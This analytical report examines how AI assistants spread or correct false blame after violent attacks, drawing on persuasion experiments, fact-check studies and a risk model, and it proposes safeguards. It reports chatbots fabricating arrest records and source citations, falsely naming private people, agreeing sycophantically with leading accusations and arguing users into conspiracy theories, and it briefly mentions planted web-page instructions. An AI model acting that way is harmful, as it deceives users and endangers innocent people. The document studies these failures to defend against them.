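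Facts are especially scarce just after an attack, so a long, detailed answer about the attacker is likely to include made-up details, such as the arrest record that Grok invented for the Idaho gunman. The detail may make the answer more convincing. But the models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, and an assistant answering a question about a stabbing normally isn't. The participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise argue with a chatbot for nine minutes.

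### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Argument can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later. Stockwell presents this system, DebunkBot, as a possible way to counter disinformation quickly.

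To find the cause, the same researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and about one in six participants went from leaning towards the theory to leaning against it. The effect was much the same when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, called the exchange a debate or halved the length of the replies. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

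This suggests that the AI did not need to seem neutral to persuade participants, at least when it had good evidence. But the comparisons could detect only large differences, so seeming neutral may still have a smaller effect. Participants who trusted AI more also changed their minds somewhat more.

A model can use the same method to spread a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to lie, except in the version that required it to use only accurate arguments.

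| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it, and belief in it fell by 14 points. The companies' safeguards therefore differed greatly, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

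The accuracy rule helped partly because GPT-4o sometimes argued against the theory once it began listing facts. But belief still rose a little, because true facts can mislead without context. After a stabbing, an assistant could answer a question about the attacker's background by listing earlier attacks by asylum seekers. Even if every item were true, the reader could come away believing something false about this attacker.

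After the experiment, an AI told the people it had misled which claims were false, and on average they then believed the theory less than they had at the start. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o argued for the theory and fell to 10 per cent after the correction. But these people read the correction within minutes, as part of the study, whereas Grok corrected its error about Christi Hill two days late and in a different thread.

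The results show what someone could do by deliberately setting up a chatbot to mislead. They are weaker evidence about the effect of an ordinary assistant giving a two-sentence answer that repeats a rumour from its search results.

### Conspiracy theories about a recent attack

DebunkBot relies on evidence, so it might fail when an attack is recent and little evidence exists. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after two shootings. They questioned Americans 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 6 to 8 days after the killing of Charlie Kirk. Among those questioned, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the Trump shooting and 1,042 held one of the Kirk shooting, for example that somebody had staged it.

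Some participants discussed their view with Google's Gemini, which had instructions to talk them out of it. Their belief fell about 7 points more than that of people who debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions. A list of 15 facts with sources lowered belief by only about 1 point.

After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, Gemini relied less on facts than DebunkBot had when discussing older conspiracy theories. It spent more of the conversation urging caution, asking what would count as evidence and recommending credible sources. An assistant may therefore be able to weaken a false belief before the facts are known.

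The test still came too late to cover the most dangerous period, because the authorities had already named both gunmen. Participants were mostly wondering about motives and cover-ups rather than choosing whom to blame. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, Gemini's replies also included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, the same kind of error that Grok and Perplexity had made in public.

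Argument may also weaken belief in accusations against a group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports this effect for theories that blame Jews. But those theories are centuries old, so an AI has far more evidence against them than against a rumour that is only hours old.

### When an AI fact-check is wrong

People who ask Grok whether a post is true want a verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments on the effects of such verdicts. In them, 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot with web search about each headline, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable".

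| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Trust rose when the chatbot confirmed a false headline, but by less than half as much as when it confirmed a true one. Perhaps some false headlines sounded odd enough that people still doubted them. A false accusation after an attack might not sound odd, particularly to someone who expected it.

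The "Unverifiable" verdict is the closest thing in this study to abstention. It lowered trust in false headlines by more than half as much as calling them false did. This suggests that an assistant could reduce trust in a false accusation by saying that nobody knows who the attacker is. But the chatbot was right about most headlines, so the figures for wrong and inconclusive verdicts are based on fewer cases, and the effect of "Unverifiable" on trust in true headlines differed between the two experiments.

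An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), people became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT was unsure about them. PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds* reports an increase of about 9 per cent. The wording may explain the difference, since a vague expression of doubt can sound like "possibly true", whereas a plain "Unverifiable" label makes clear that the claim has no support yet.

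### Whether people see the machine as neutral

He and colleagues gave one chatbot left-leaning sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. Most participants noticed the slant, yet the verdicts changed their trust in headlines even when the chatbot's politics were far from their own. People may follow a verdict even when they don't think its source is neutral.

Grok's reputation seems to matter more. *@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, which did not happen with Perplexity. On X, people who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats. If Grok has a similar following elsewhere, its confirmation may be most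 persuasive to people on the right, some of whom are already inclined to believe an accusation against a migrant.

*Fact-check?* found that Grok called 51 per cent of posts true when it gave a clear verdict, so it does not simply confirm whatever people ask about. The study also surveyed 1,000 American adults, who typically guessed that the share was about half. A "true" from Grok therefore seems informative, which can make a wrong one more persuasive than it would be from a bot known to agree with everybody.

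### Agreement with what the user already suspects

AI researchers call an assistant's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this could distort beliefs even if the user reasons sensibly. The assistant picks examples that fit what the user has suggested, and the user takes them for independent evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows the problem:

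odds after a "yes" = odds before × (chance of "yes" if the claim is true ÷ chance of "yes" if it is false)

Suppose a user thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and believes the assistant says "yes" to 80 per cent of true accusations and 20 per cent of false ones. One "yes" should then make the user 80 per cent sure the accusation is true, and a second, independent "yes" should make them 94 per cent sure. But if the assistant in fact agrees with anything the user suggests, it is equally likely to say "yes" whether the accusation is true or false, so the user should have stayed at 50 per cent.

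The most closely related experiments concern personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 1,604 people either read an AI's response to an invented dispute or discussed one of their own with an AI. When the AI took their side, it changed how they judged the dispute and made them less willing to repair the relationship. Being enraged by a stabbing is different from falling out with a friend, but people in both situations may be looking for approval of their anger.

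It is unclear how often assistants agree with false accusations after an attack. They accept some false premises, but many people who ask "is this true?" doubt the post and are not hoping for a "yes". The risk that an assistant will agree is greater when the user asks a leading question or keeps pressing after being told that nobody knows.

### From belief to action

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

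The models and strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Helping people plan how they would act produced more signatures, and combining all the methods produced the most. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

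If anger works similarly, the arguments in the conspiracy experiments are a poor guide to the danger of a riot. A riot requires people who are already hostile to turn up, and the list of protest locations that Tommy Robinson posted before the Belfast riot gave them a practical reason to. An assistant that helped people find a protest could add more to that danger than one that argued about the attacker. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute, so the experiment does not show that AI could persuade anyone to commit arson.

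People also seem more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. In Costello and colleagues' experiments promoting conspiracy theories, some participants wrote a mock social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After Claude, Gemini or Grok had argued for a theory, belief rose by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, which could have been chance. A rumour can still spread widely if one of the few people willing to post it has a large following.

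In the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked directly about support for political violence and threats. Talking people out of their theories didn't change that support. It averaged about 12 on a 100-point scale with or without the debunking, so it had little room to fall.

A survey of this size probably includes very few people who would commit violence. If one adult in 1,000 would join an attack on a mosque, an experiment with 1,000 participants would include about one such person, so AI could double the number of potential attackers without the researchers noticing. The participants were also calm and alone, whereas rioters encourage one another.

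A small average effect could still matter among extreme people. Suppose readiness for violence follows a bell curve, and only the 0.135 per cent of people more than three standard deviations above the average would attack. If AI made everyone readier by a tenth of a standard deviation, that share would rise to 0.187 per cent, or 38 per cent more attackers. But the people at the extreme may not change at all, because they are already convinced. The petition experiment gives this some support, since opinions changed mostly among the unconvinced.

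### Whether attackers need convincing

There is a good case that persuasion hardly matters. The crowd outside the Southport mosque formed without any known help from an AI assistant, and in Rainpada the villagers beat five strangers to death within minutes of suspecting them. People who already hate a group need only a name or a place. If Horowitz is right that rumours also work as a signal to gather, some people in the crowd may not need to believe the story. On this view, an assistant is dangerous because it can supply or spread a name, even if its answer is unconvincing.

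The opposing argument is that AI could persuade people who would otherwise hesitate. Many people who see an accusation probably do nothing because it might be wrong, and they know that anonymous posters lie. Confirmation from a machine with no apparent stake could remove that doubt. It also gives them something to show other people, as the far-right group in Belfast tried to do with Gemini's supposed answer. The headline experiments show that a wrong confirmation can raise trust in a false claim.

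The second case is stronger when the accusation is against a particular person. Someone thinking of threatening Hill had to believe that she was the officer in the video, so a false confirmation could persuade them to do it and a clear denial could prevent it. When the accusation is against a group, the identity of the attacker matters less. Many people who blamed Muslims for the Southport killings would probably have kept blaming them even if every assistant had told them that "Ali Al-Shakati" did not exist.

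## How large the added risk is and what a proportionate response means

The added risk from AI assistants is the expected amount of violence with them in use minus the expected amount without them. Nobody has measured it, but writing it as a product separates the parts that researchers could measure from the part that is mostly guesswork:

added risk per year = (trigger events × false-answer chance × tipping chance × harm) − violence prevented

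Trigger events are the easiest part to count, although the total depends on how serious an attack must be to qualify. CETaS counted 15 crises over about 18 months, or about ten a year, but included only those in which AI played some part.

The false-answer chance is the chance that an assistant asserts a false attribution after a given event. The nearest data come from NewsGuard, whose testers found chatbots repeating false claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025. That rate is per answer, not per event. If thousands of people ask about the same stabbing, somebody will almost certainly get a wrong answer, but it usually won't spread. It makes more sense to count only events after which a false answer reaches many people, either because a public reply spreads or because many users get the same error.

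The tipping chance is the chance that this false answer causes violence that would not otherwise have happened. A riot doesn't count if the crowd would have gathered anyway. No direct data exist on the tipping chance.

Harm is the number of people whom the violence kills, injures or drives from their homes. Adding these together is crude, but past riots provide figures for them. The Belfast riots injured 49 police officers and drove about 200 people from their homes.

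### A worked example

The American "Pizzagate" case gives a starting point for estimating the tipping chance. In 2016 many people believed a false theory that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, and one gunman attacked the restaurant. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, puts the number of believers at many thousands, while Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues put it at hundreds of thousands.

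Suppose one in every 100,000 people who believe a false accusation carries out an attack. An assistant's false answer then has about a 1 in 100 chance of causing an attack if it convinces 1,000 people who would not otherwise have believed the accusation, and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it convinces only one. An answer usually convinces far fewer such people than it has readers.

This rate could be too high, because Pizzagate is famous for the attack it led to, and most false theories with as many believers probably lead to none. It could also be too low for the hours after a stabbing, when people may be readier to act. A riot also works differently from a lone attack, since it needs many people but can draw in some who would never have acted alone.

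The values below are illustrative, for a country about the size of Britain:

| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger events a year | 5 | 20 |
| False-answer chance | 10% | 50% |
| Tipping chance | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| People harmed when violence follows | 10 | 250 |
| Result: people harmed a year, before subtracting violence prevented | 0.00005 | 25 |

The low values amount to one person harmed every 20,000 years, and the high values to 25 people every year.

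The tipping chance accounts for more of this gap than everything else combined. Setting it high and everything else low gives 0.05 people a year, compared with 0.025 when it is low and everything else is high. Researchers could narrow the other ranges by listing attacks, testing assistants while the facts are still missing, and reading police records. To narrow the tipping chance, they would need to know what a crowd or a lone attacker would have done if one answer had been different.

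### Violence that assistants prevent

An assistant that corrects a rumour may stop an attack, and the same kind of product describes this:

violence prevented = trigger events × correction chance × calming chance × harm avoided

The calming chance is the chance that a correction stops violence that would otherwise have happened. This example uses the high values above and assumes that assistants correct a rumour for many people after 40 per cent of events. If each correction has a 1 in 500 chance of stopping violence, corrections spare 4 people a year, and the added risk falls from 25 to 21. If the chance is 1 in 50, corrections spare 40 people a year, and assistants on balance spare 15. It is therefore uncertain whether assistants increase or reduce violence overall.

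Chatbots could increase or reduce the overall risk of violence. A false name can give an attacker a target he did not have, whereas a correction has to reach and persuade someone who is already angry. But corrections may be more common than errors, since the chatbots in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit debunked false claims almost twice as often as they repeated them. Without chatbots, people would also turn to other sources, and ordinary search results did worse than chatbots in the test by NPR and NewsGuard. However, those tests used claims that fact-checkers had already refuted. The balance of harm and benefit is probably worst in the first hours after an attack, when chatbots have no published answer to find, and improves once the police have described the suspect.

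### Why a quiet record cannot settle it

No known assault has resulted from an assistant's error. How reassuring this is depends on how many opportunities there have been. If the tipping chance is q, the chance that n false answers all pass without causing violence is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit for q:

q ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 30 widely seen false answers lead to no violence, one can be fairly confident that the chance of such an answer tipping a situation into violence is below 1 in 10. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100 takes about 300 such answers without violence, and 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. At ten answers a year, reaching 3,000 would take 300 years. These estimates also depend on somebody noticing when an assistant has caused an attack, which is doubtful when the answer was private.

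Estimates of harm have a similar weakness, because they can miss a tail risk, a harm that is very unlikely on any one occasion but very large when it happens. Suppose that each outbreak of violence has a 99 per cent chance of harming 20 people and a 1 per cent chance of harming 10,000. The average is about 120. But a researcher who studied 50 outbreaks would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no large one, and would then put the average at 20.

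Such arithmetic is not evidence that a disaster is coming, because it applies to any new technology, and equally to disasters that assistants might prevent. It deserves more weight when the disaster has a plausible cause, and here an assistant could give thousands of people the same false name for the attacker on the night of an attack. Also, the years without such a disaster were years when few people used chatbots for news.

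### What the Full Fact and Westminster study adds

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged false claims one at a time. They found 46 with some potential to cause a specific harm, and another 66 for which some step between the claim and harm failed.

The assessors took their questions in order and stopped at the first "no", so if few people believed a claim, the assessors did not ask what its believers might do. Only six items failed on the last question, about capacity and motivation, but this probably understates how often believers can't or won't act.

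The assessors thought that only two of the 112 items could trigger or justify unrest, so the figure of 46 greatly overstates the number that could lead to violence. The 46 items had 78 possible consequences between them, in eight fields that included scams, bad health advice and distrust of the police. Eight items made false claims about Muslims or migrants that could harden attitudes over time.

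Views were a poor guide to potential harm. Twenty-two items had at least a million views, and most of these had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, much like the sample as a whole. A large audience matters when a harm needs many people, such as a boycott, or one very unusual person, as Pizzagate did. It matters much less when a small audience already includes someone able to cause the harm. In one example from the study, Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, learned of a false theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. Few South Africans had heard of the theory, but Mbeki changed the country's health policy, with disastrous results. After an attack, a false name seen by 200 neighbours of the accused person may be more dangerous than one seen by ten million people on another continent.

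The method guards against speculation. Cunliffe-Jones explains that it counts an item as potentially harmful only if earlier research shows that similar claims have caused or contributed to that harm. This could make the method slow to recognise new kinds of harm, which is a small problem for false names, since they have a long history, but a larger one for anything that only AI makes possible.

The sample has other limits besides the fact-checkers' choice of claims and the near absence of chatbot text. Full Fact was certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 items and almost certain in 13 more, so the study cannot show how much of the potential harm depended on AI. It also assessed what each claim could do, and Cunliffe-Jones writes that independent researchers still need to compare such forecasts with what happened. The study's count of two false claims that could cause unrest therefore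 does not give the chance that such a claim tips a situation into violence.

Even so, a consistent set of questions is better than the usual practice. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), an interview study of 23 professional fact-checkers, found that they treated harm as central when choosing which claims to check, but that their methods were typically ad hoc.

### Tests of proportion

A response is proportionate if the harm it prevents justifies its costs, allowing for how uncertain both are. Five tests help to judge this.

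The first things to assess are how likely a false claim is to cause violence and how severe that violence would be, and one can be low when the other is high. A false claim that names a private individual may be unlikely to cause an attack, but an attack could kill that person. A vague claim about a group may reach far more people but only confirm what they already thought.

A response to this risk can also suppress accurate information and lawful speech. An assistant that refused every question about an attack would withhold police statements along with rumours, and its users would go back to social media. Users would lose little except an occasional correct guess if it only declined to name a suspect until a reliable source had done so.

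Because a killing is irreversible, a short delay is reasonable when an assistant can still give a name an hour later. A permanent penalty is harder to justify. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues recommend that platforms permanently bar people who repeatedly fail to disclose AI-generated content on a list of topics that includes sport. Their finding that most of the items they examined were largely harmless counts against such a broad rule, at least as a way to prevent riots, though they were also concerned with scams and health.

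The last test is whether a measure applies only during an event. A restriction that begins with an attack and ends when the police have published the main facts is much less of a burden than one that applies all year. The restriction needs a clear end point, because officials could otherwise keep calling the situation an emergency.

These tests matter more than usual because the estimates differ so much. A measure that halved the risk would spare about 12 people a year with the high values above, but only one person every 40,000 years with the low values. The safest choices are therefore measures that impose so little burden that they would be worth keeping even if the risk turns out to be tiny.

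### The case for precaution

One argument for precaution is that violence can follow an attack so quickly that a company that waited for proof of harm would have to design its response during a riot. In Southport, about 32 hours passed between the stabbings and the violence at the mosque. In Belfast, it was less than a day.

AI-generated falsehoods are also becoming more common. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24 per cent of Full Fact's checks during the study period, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) quotes the charity's warning that Britain risks falling behind if it keeps responding in a "piecemeal and reactive way". In a poll for Full Fact, 66 per cent of people thought ministers were doing too little about AI-generated misinformation.

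The growth in fact-checks shows that there is more to check, which is a reason to prepare but not evidence that violence is becoming more likely. The poll is even weaker evidence because it measures how worried people are.

### The case against alarm

People may fear misinformation largely because they think others fall for it easily. In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2023) drew this conclusion from surveys in Britain and the United States. They accept that some concern is warranted but think many of the fears are exaggerated.

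Alarmist warnings about disinformation can do harm. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, divided about 1,800 Americans into three groups. One read an alarming article about disinformation, another read a balanced one, and the third read nothing. The alarming article increased support for heavy restrictions on online speech and lowered satisfaction with American democracy. The balanced article made disinformation seem less threatening and did not increase support for restrictions.

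The effects were small, though each person read only one short article. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also say their argument does not cover countries at war or countries without strong media institutions, where they think disinformation is more dangerous. It concerns disinformation as a problem for a whole society, so it applies less well to one town on the night of an attack.

Warnings can also make people doubt true reports. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed Canadian adults videos about what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can do. Afterwards, participants were more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones. After a stabbing, people this sceptical might dismiss the police statement along with the rumour.

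The wording of a warning may matter. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes an experiment with search results on medical topics. A banner about the reputation of sources lowered trust in accurate results by about a quarter of a point on the rating scale, while a banner saying that information was still evolving did not. Neither banner lowered trust in false results, so the first did only harm. The second is also more honest after an attack.

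Labels on AI-generated content have mixed results too. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews studies in which labels helped counter misinformation and others in which they reduced belief in true claims or made unlabelled fakes more believable. A standard disclaimer may do very little. Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* reports that Australian researchers found a biased AI-generated article was likely to influence readers even after reminders not to trust the source.

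However, people who lose trust in news can still turn to good information. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports an experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Making them more aware of AI-generated images lowered their trust in news, including in that newspaper. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 per cent, and more of them were still subscribers five months later. They seem to have valued a reliable source more once they worried about fakes. These readers already relied on a newspaper, but many people looking for news of an attack may not.

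Together, these experiments are a reason to avoid general warnings that nothing online is reliable, but a much weaker reason to avoid telling people that a particular claim is unconfirmed and where the police will publish the facts.

### Where the two sides differ

People who disagree about the size of the risk have little reason to disagree about narrow measures that are easy to adopt. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can still accept that an assistant should not name a person as a killer without a reliable source, because the rule is as much about fairness to that person as about preventing a riot.

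They do disagree about measures that would withhold true information or restrict many people's speech. Such measures are hard to justify without evidence that the tipping chance is near the high end of the range, and there is currently none. One well-documented case could change that, such as an attacker whose chat history showed that he first got an innocent person's name from an assistant.

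## Safeguards in the AI assistant

Developers can add several checks that run before an assistant answers a question about an attack and make a false attribution less likely. None requires the assistant to refuse to discuss the attack. The evidence for these checks is mostly indirect, because it comes from past errors and tests on older or invented claims, not from trials during an attack.

### Recognising that the event is still unfolding

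An assistant needs stricter rules in the first hours after an attack than it does a year later, so it must detect how recent the event is. Software can look for signs of an information void, such as search results that go back only an hour, reports that disagree about the number of victims, or thousands of users suddenly asking about the same town. Any of these signs could trigger a fresh search and the stricter rules.

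Google must already have some way of detecting breaking news, since it turns off AI Overviews for some searches about it. Stockwell describes a related system, the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool, which uses AI to classify posts during live incidents. After the 2024 riots, it showed how quickly false claims about Southport had spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. An assistant has a harder task because it must detect an attack while there are still few posts to analyse.

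The main drawback of detecting questions about recent attacks is false alarms. Suppose an assistant receives a million questions about the news, and 1,000 of them concern an attack in the past day. A detector that catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag 950 questions correctly and 19,980 by mistake, so only about one flag in 22 would be right. That is acceptable if a flag only triggers another search, but not if it makes the assistant refuse to answer.

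A detector will also miss some attacks, particularly those that only a small local outlet has reported. If the assistant then answers without searching, it may deny that the attack happened. Anthropic guards against this for one event in its published system prompt for Claude Opus 5, the text that the model receives before each conversation. In it, Anthropic warns Claude that the situation may have changed and tells it to check for newer information when it can search. Extending that instruction to any reported attack would require little more than the extra search.

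### Choosing sources

The assistant can prioritize police statements, court records and established news outlets over viral posts, and count copies of the same post as one source. Tests by Suzgun, Xie and their colleagues support this approach, because assistants rarely erred once they had found the right source and more often declined to answer after reading that the answer was unknown.

This preference sometimes delays accurate information, because a witness may post it before the police confirm it. Officials also make mistakes, as New York police did about Camden Lee. The assistant should therefore attribute what it repeats. Belfast police first said, wrongly, that the suspect was Somali, so an assistant repeating this would have been accurate only if it attributed the claim to them.

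Ranking sources fails when a bad source looks like a good one. The Independent reports an estimate of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many with little or no human oversight. A developer could instead use a list of approved outlets, but it would probably favour large national outlets over a local paper with a reporter at the scene.

Web pages can also contain text meant to give the assistant orders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to ignore such instructions by default. ChatGPT should therefore not obey a page that orders it to name a suspect, but it can still summarise a false accusation on the same page, because the rule covers only instructions.

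### Correcting an unsupported premise

If a user asks "Why did the asylum seeker do it?", the assistant should address the assumption that the attacker is an asylum seeker before it discusses any motive. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The word "unsupported" matters because 40 minutes after an attack, no reliable source can say that the premise is false. An assistant that replies "No, he isn't an asylum seeker" is also guessing, and if it is wrong, people who suspect a cover-up can use a screenshot of the reply as evidence.

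The wording should be plain. In experiments by He and colleagues, a clear "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, while vaguer doubt from ChatGPT may have raised it in an older experiment. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the recommended answer gives the reasons that reports suggest and adds that neither company has confirmed them. That hedge suits a takeover, but after a stabbing, "there are reports suggesting that he is an asylum seeker" would make a viral post sound like journalism.

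Correcting a premise can irritate users who only wanted a quick answer, and some will argue. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The assistant restates the scientific consensus once and adds that it is not there to persuade. An assistant could likewise repeat its short answer to a user who insists that the attacker was a migrant.

Models still miss many false premises, so the instruction alone is not enough. OpenAI also states that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. Developers can test this automatically by asking a neutral and a leading version of the same question and comparing the answers.

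### Naming a private person

A reasonable rule is to name a private person as an attacker only after police, prosecutors or a court have done so, or after several news organisations have confirmed the name, each from its own source. If three newsrooms have separate sources and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000 (0.05³), but it is still 5 per cent if they all copied the same post. Several journalists repeated the false claim about Sunil Tripathi after the Boston bombing, so an assistant that only counted reports could have named him too.

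How sure should an assistant be before it gives a name? OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none. Suppose a correct name is worth one point, no name is worth nothing and a wrong name costs L points. Naming someone is then worthwhile only if the chance p that the name is right meets this condition:

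p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If naming the wrong person does as much harm as naming the right one does good, the assistant should name a suspect when it is more than 50 per cent sure. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, it needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. After an attack, the harm is large compared with the benefit, because users gain little from learning the right name an hour earlier, while an innocent person may have to flee home.

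The rule would have stopped Grok from naming Christi Hill and Tristan Parsons, even though people had already accused both. It would not have protected Camden Lee, because the police had accused him. It can fail if the model invents the confirmation, as Grok did when it cited CNN and The New York Times against Michael Mallinson. Ordinary software could catch that by checking that the cited page exists and contains the name. The rule also has to cover descriptions, because "a retired banker from Toronto who used to work at" a particular bank may identify a man as clearly as his name would.

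Sometimes the user supplies the name and asks, for example, whether Hill is the officer in the video. A flat refusal would leave the accusation unanswered. The assistant should report a denial if a reliable source has published one, and otherwise state that no reliable source links her to the arrest. It should not add her photograph, employer or home town.

### Photographs and videos

An assistant can decline to identify a stranger from their face but still help with a picture by describing the scene, reading a street sign or finding an earlier copy that shows the picture is old. It should also decline to "unmask" or sharpen a face. Stockwell reports that AI tools changed the facial structure and even the shirt in images of the suspect in the Charlie Kirk shooting, and warns that such errors could lead to innocent people being targeted or detained.

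In an OpenAI example about a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, the assistant is supposed to ask for the name of the medicine, and guessing that it looks like ibuprofen breaks the rules. A blurry face deserves at least as much caution, since the person in the picture cannot correct a wrong guess.

This safeguard prevents some useful identifications, such as confirming from his face that the man who disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach was Ahmed al-Ahmed. The assistant can still take his name from news reports about the footage, under the same rule it uses for names in text. The safeguard is weakest here, because an assistant that never compares faces may still copy a false name from a caption. A determined user can also try a different face-search tool.

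### Dating the answer and correcting it later

An answer about an attack should give the time of the latest official statement and the time of the search. OpenAI's example of a good answer about Paraguay's population starts with the date of the estimate, but after a stabbing the hour matters more because the known facts can change within a day. The Belfast police corrected the suspect's nationality in less than three hours. If a screenshot of the earlier answer had shown these times, readers would at least have had a reason to check for an update.

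The answer itself should include the time of the search, because people often crop screenshots. Software should insert this time, since a model may make one up. A timestamp can mislead readers who assume the newest source is the best one. For example, a rumour posted at 2.39 pm is not more reliable than a police statement from 2.25 pm.

Some wrong answers will still reach users. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should acknowledge a significant error immediately and correct it. But a chatbot normally writes only when a user writes to it, so someone who closes the chat at 3 pm will not see a correction at 5 pm. A company could record which answers relied on a particular claim and notify the users who received them when a reliable source refutes it. In the conspiracy experiments, prompt corrections reversed the effect of an AI's false claims, which is some evidence that such notices could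 work.

Such notices reduce users' privacy, because the company must keep and search their conversations about a crime. They may also remind users of a forgotten rumour, and they will not reach anyone who saw only a screenshot.

The accused person also needs a quick way to report an error, even if they have never used the product. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* gives an email address for reporting inaccurate or harmful answers, and users can also report these answers in the product. An address like this would help someone in Hill's position only if an employee read the message within minutes and could block the claim in new answers.

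### Three answers to one question

Suppose the town-centre stabbing took place at 2 pm on a Tuesday, and a user asks, "I heard an asylum seeker did it, is that true?" At 2.40 pm a good answer would be:

> No reliable source has confirmed that. Police said at 2.25 pm that they had arrested a man after the stabbings in the town centre. They haven't released his name or said anything about his background. They're asking people to stay away from Market Street, and they'll post updates on their website. I last checked at 2.40 pm.

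Six hours after the attack, the police have published more but have not answered the question:

> Police still haven't said. At 7 pm they said the man is 24 and lives in the town, and that they aren't looking for anyone else. They haven't given his nationality or immigration status. They also said a name going around online is wrong. Their next statement is due at 9 am tomorrow. I last checked at 8 pm.

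This answer does not repeat the wrong name, because the user did not ask about it and may not have seen it.

By Thursday the police have charged the man and described him. If the rumour was false, the answer can be short:

> No. Police say the man they've charged was born in Leicester and is a British citizen. He appeared in court this morning, and the next hearing is on 14 May. I last checked at 2 pm on Thursday.

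If the rumour was true, the answer should be just as direct:

> Yes. The Home Office says the man charged by police applied for asylum in 2024 and is waiting for a decision. He appeared in court this morning and hasn't entered a plea. The next hearing is on 14 May. I last checked at 2 pm on Thursday.

The last answer may make some readers angrier, but an assistant that left it out would be withholding a published fact. People who noticed would have good reason to distrust the assistant the next time it called a claim "not confirmed".

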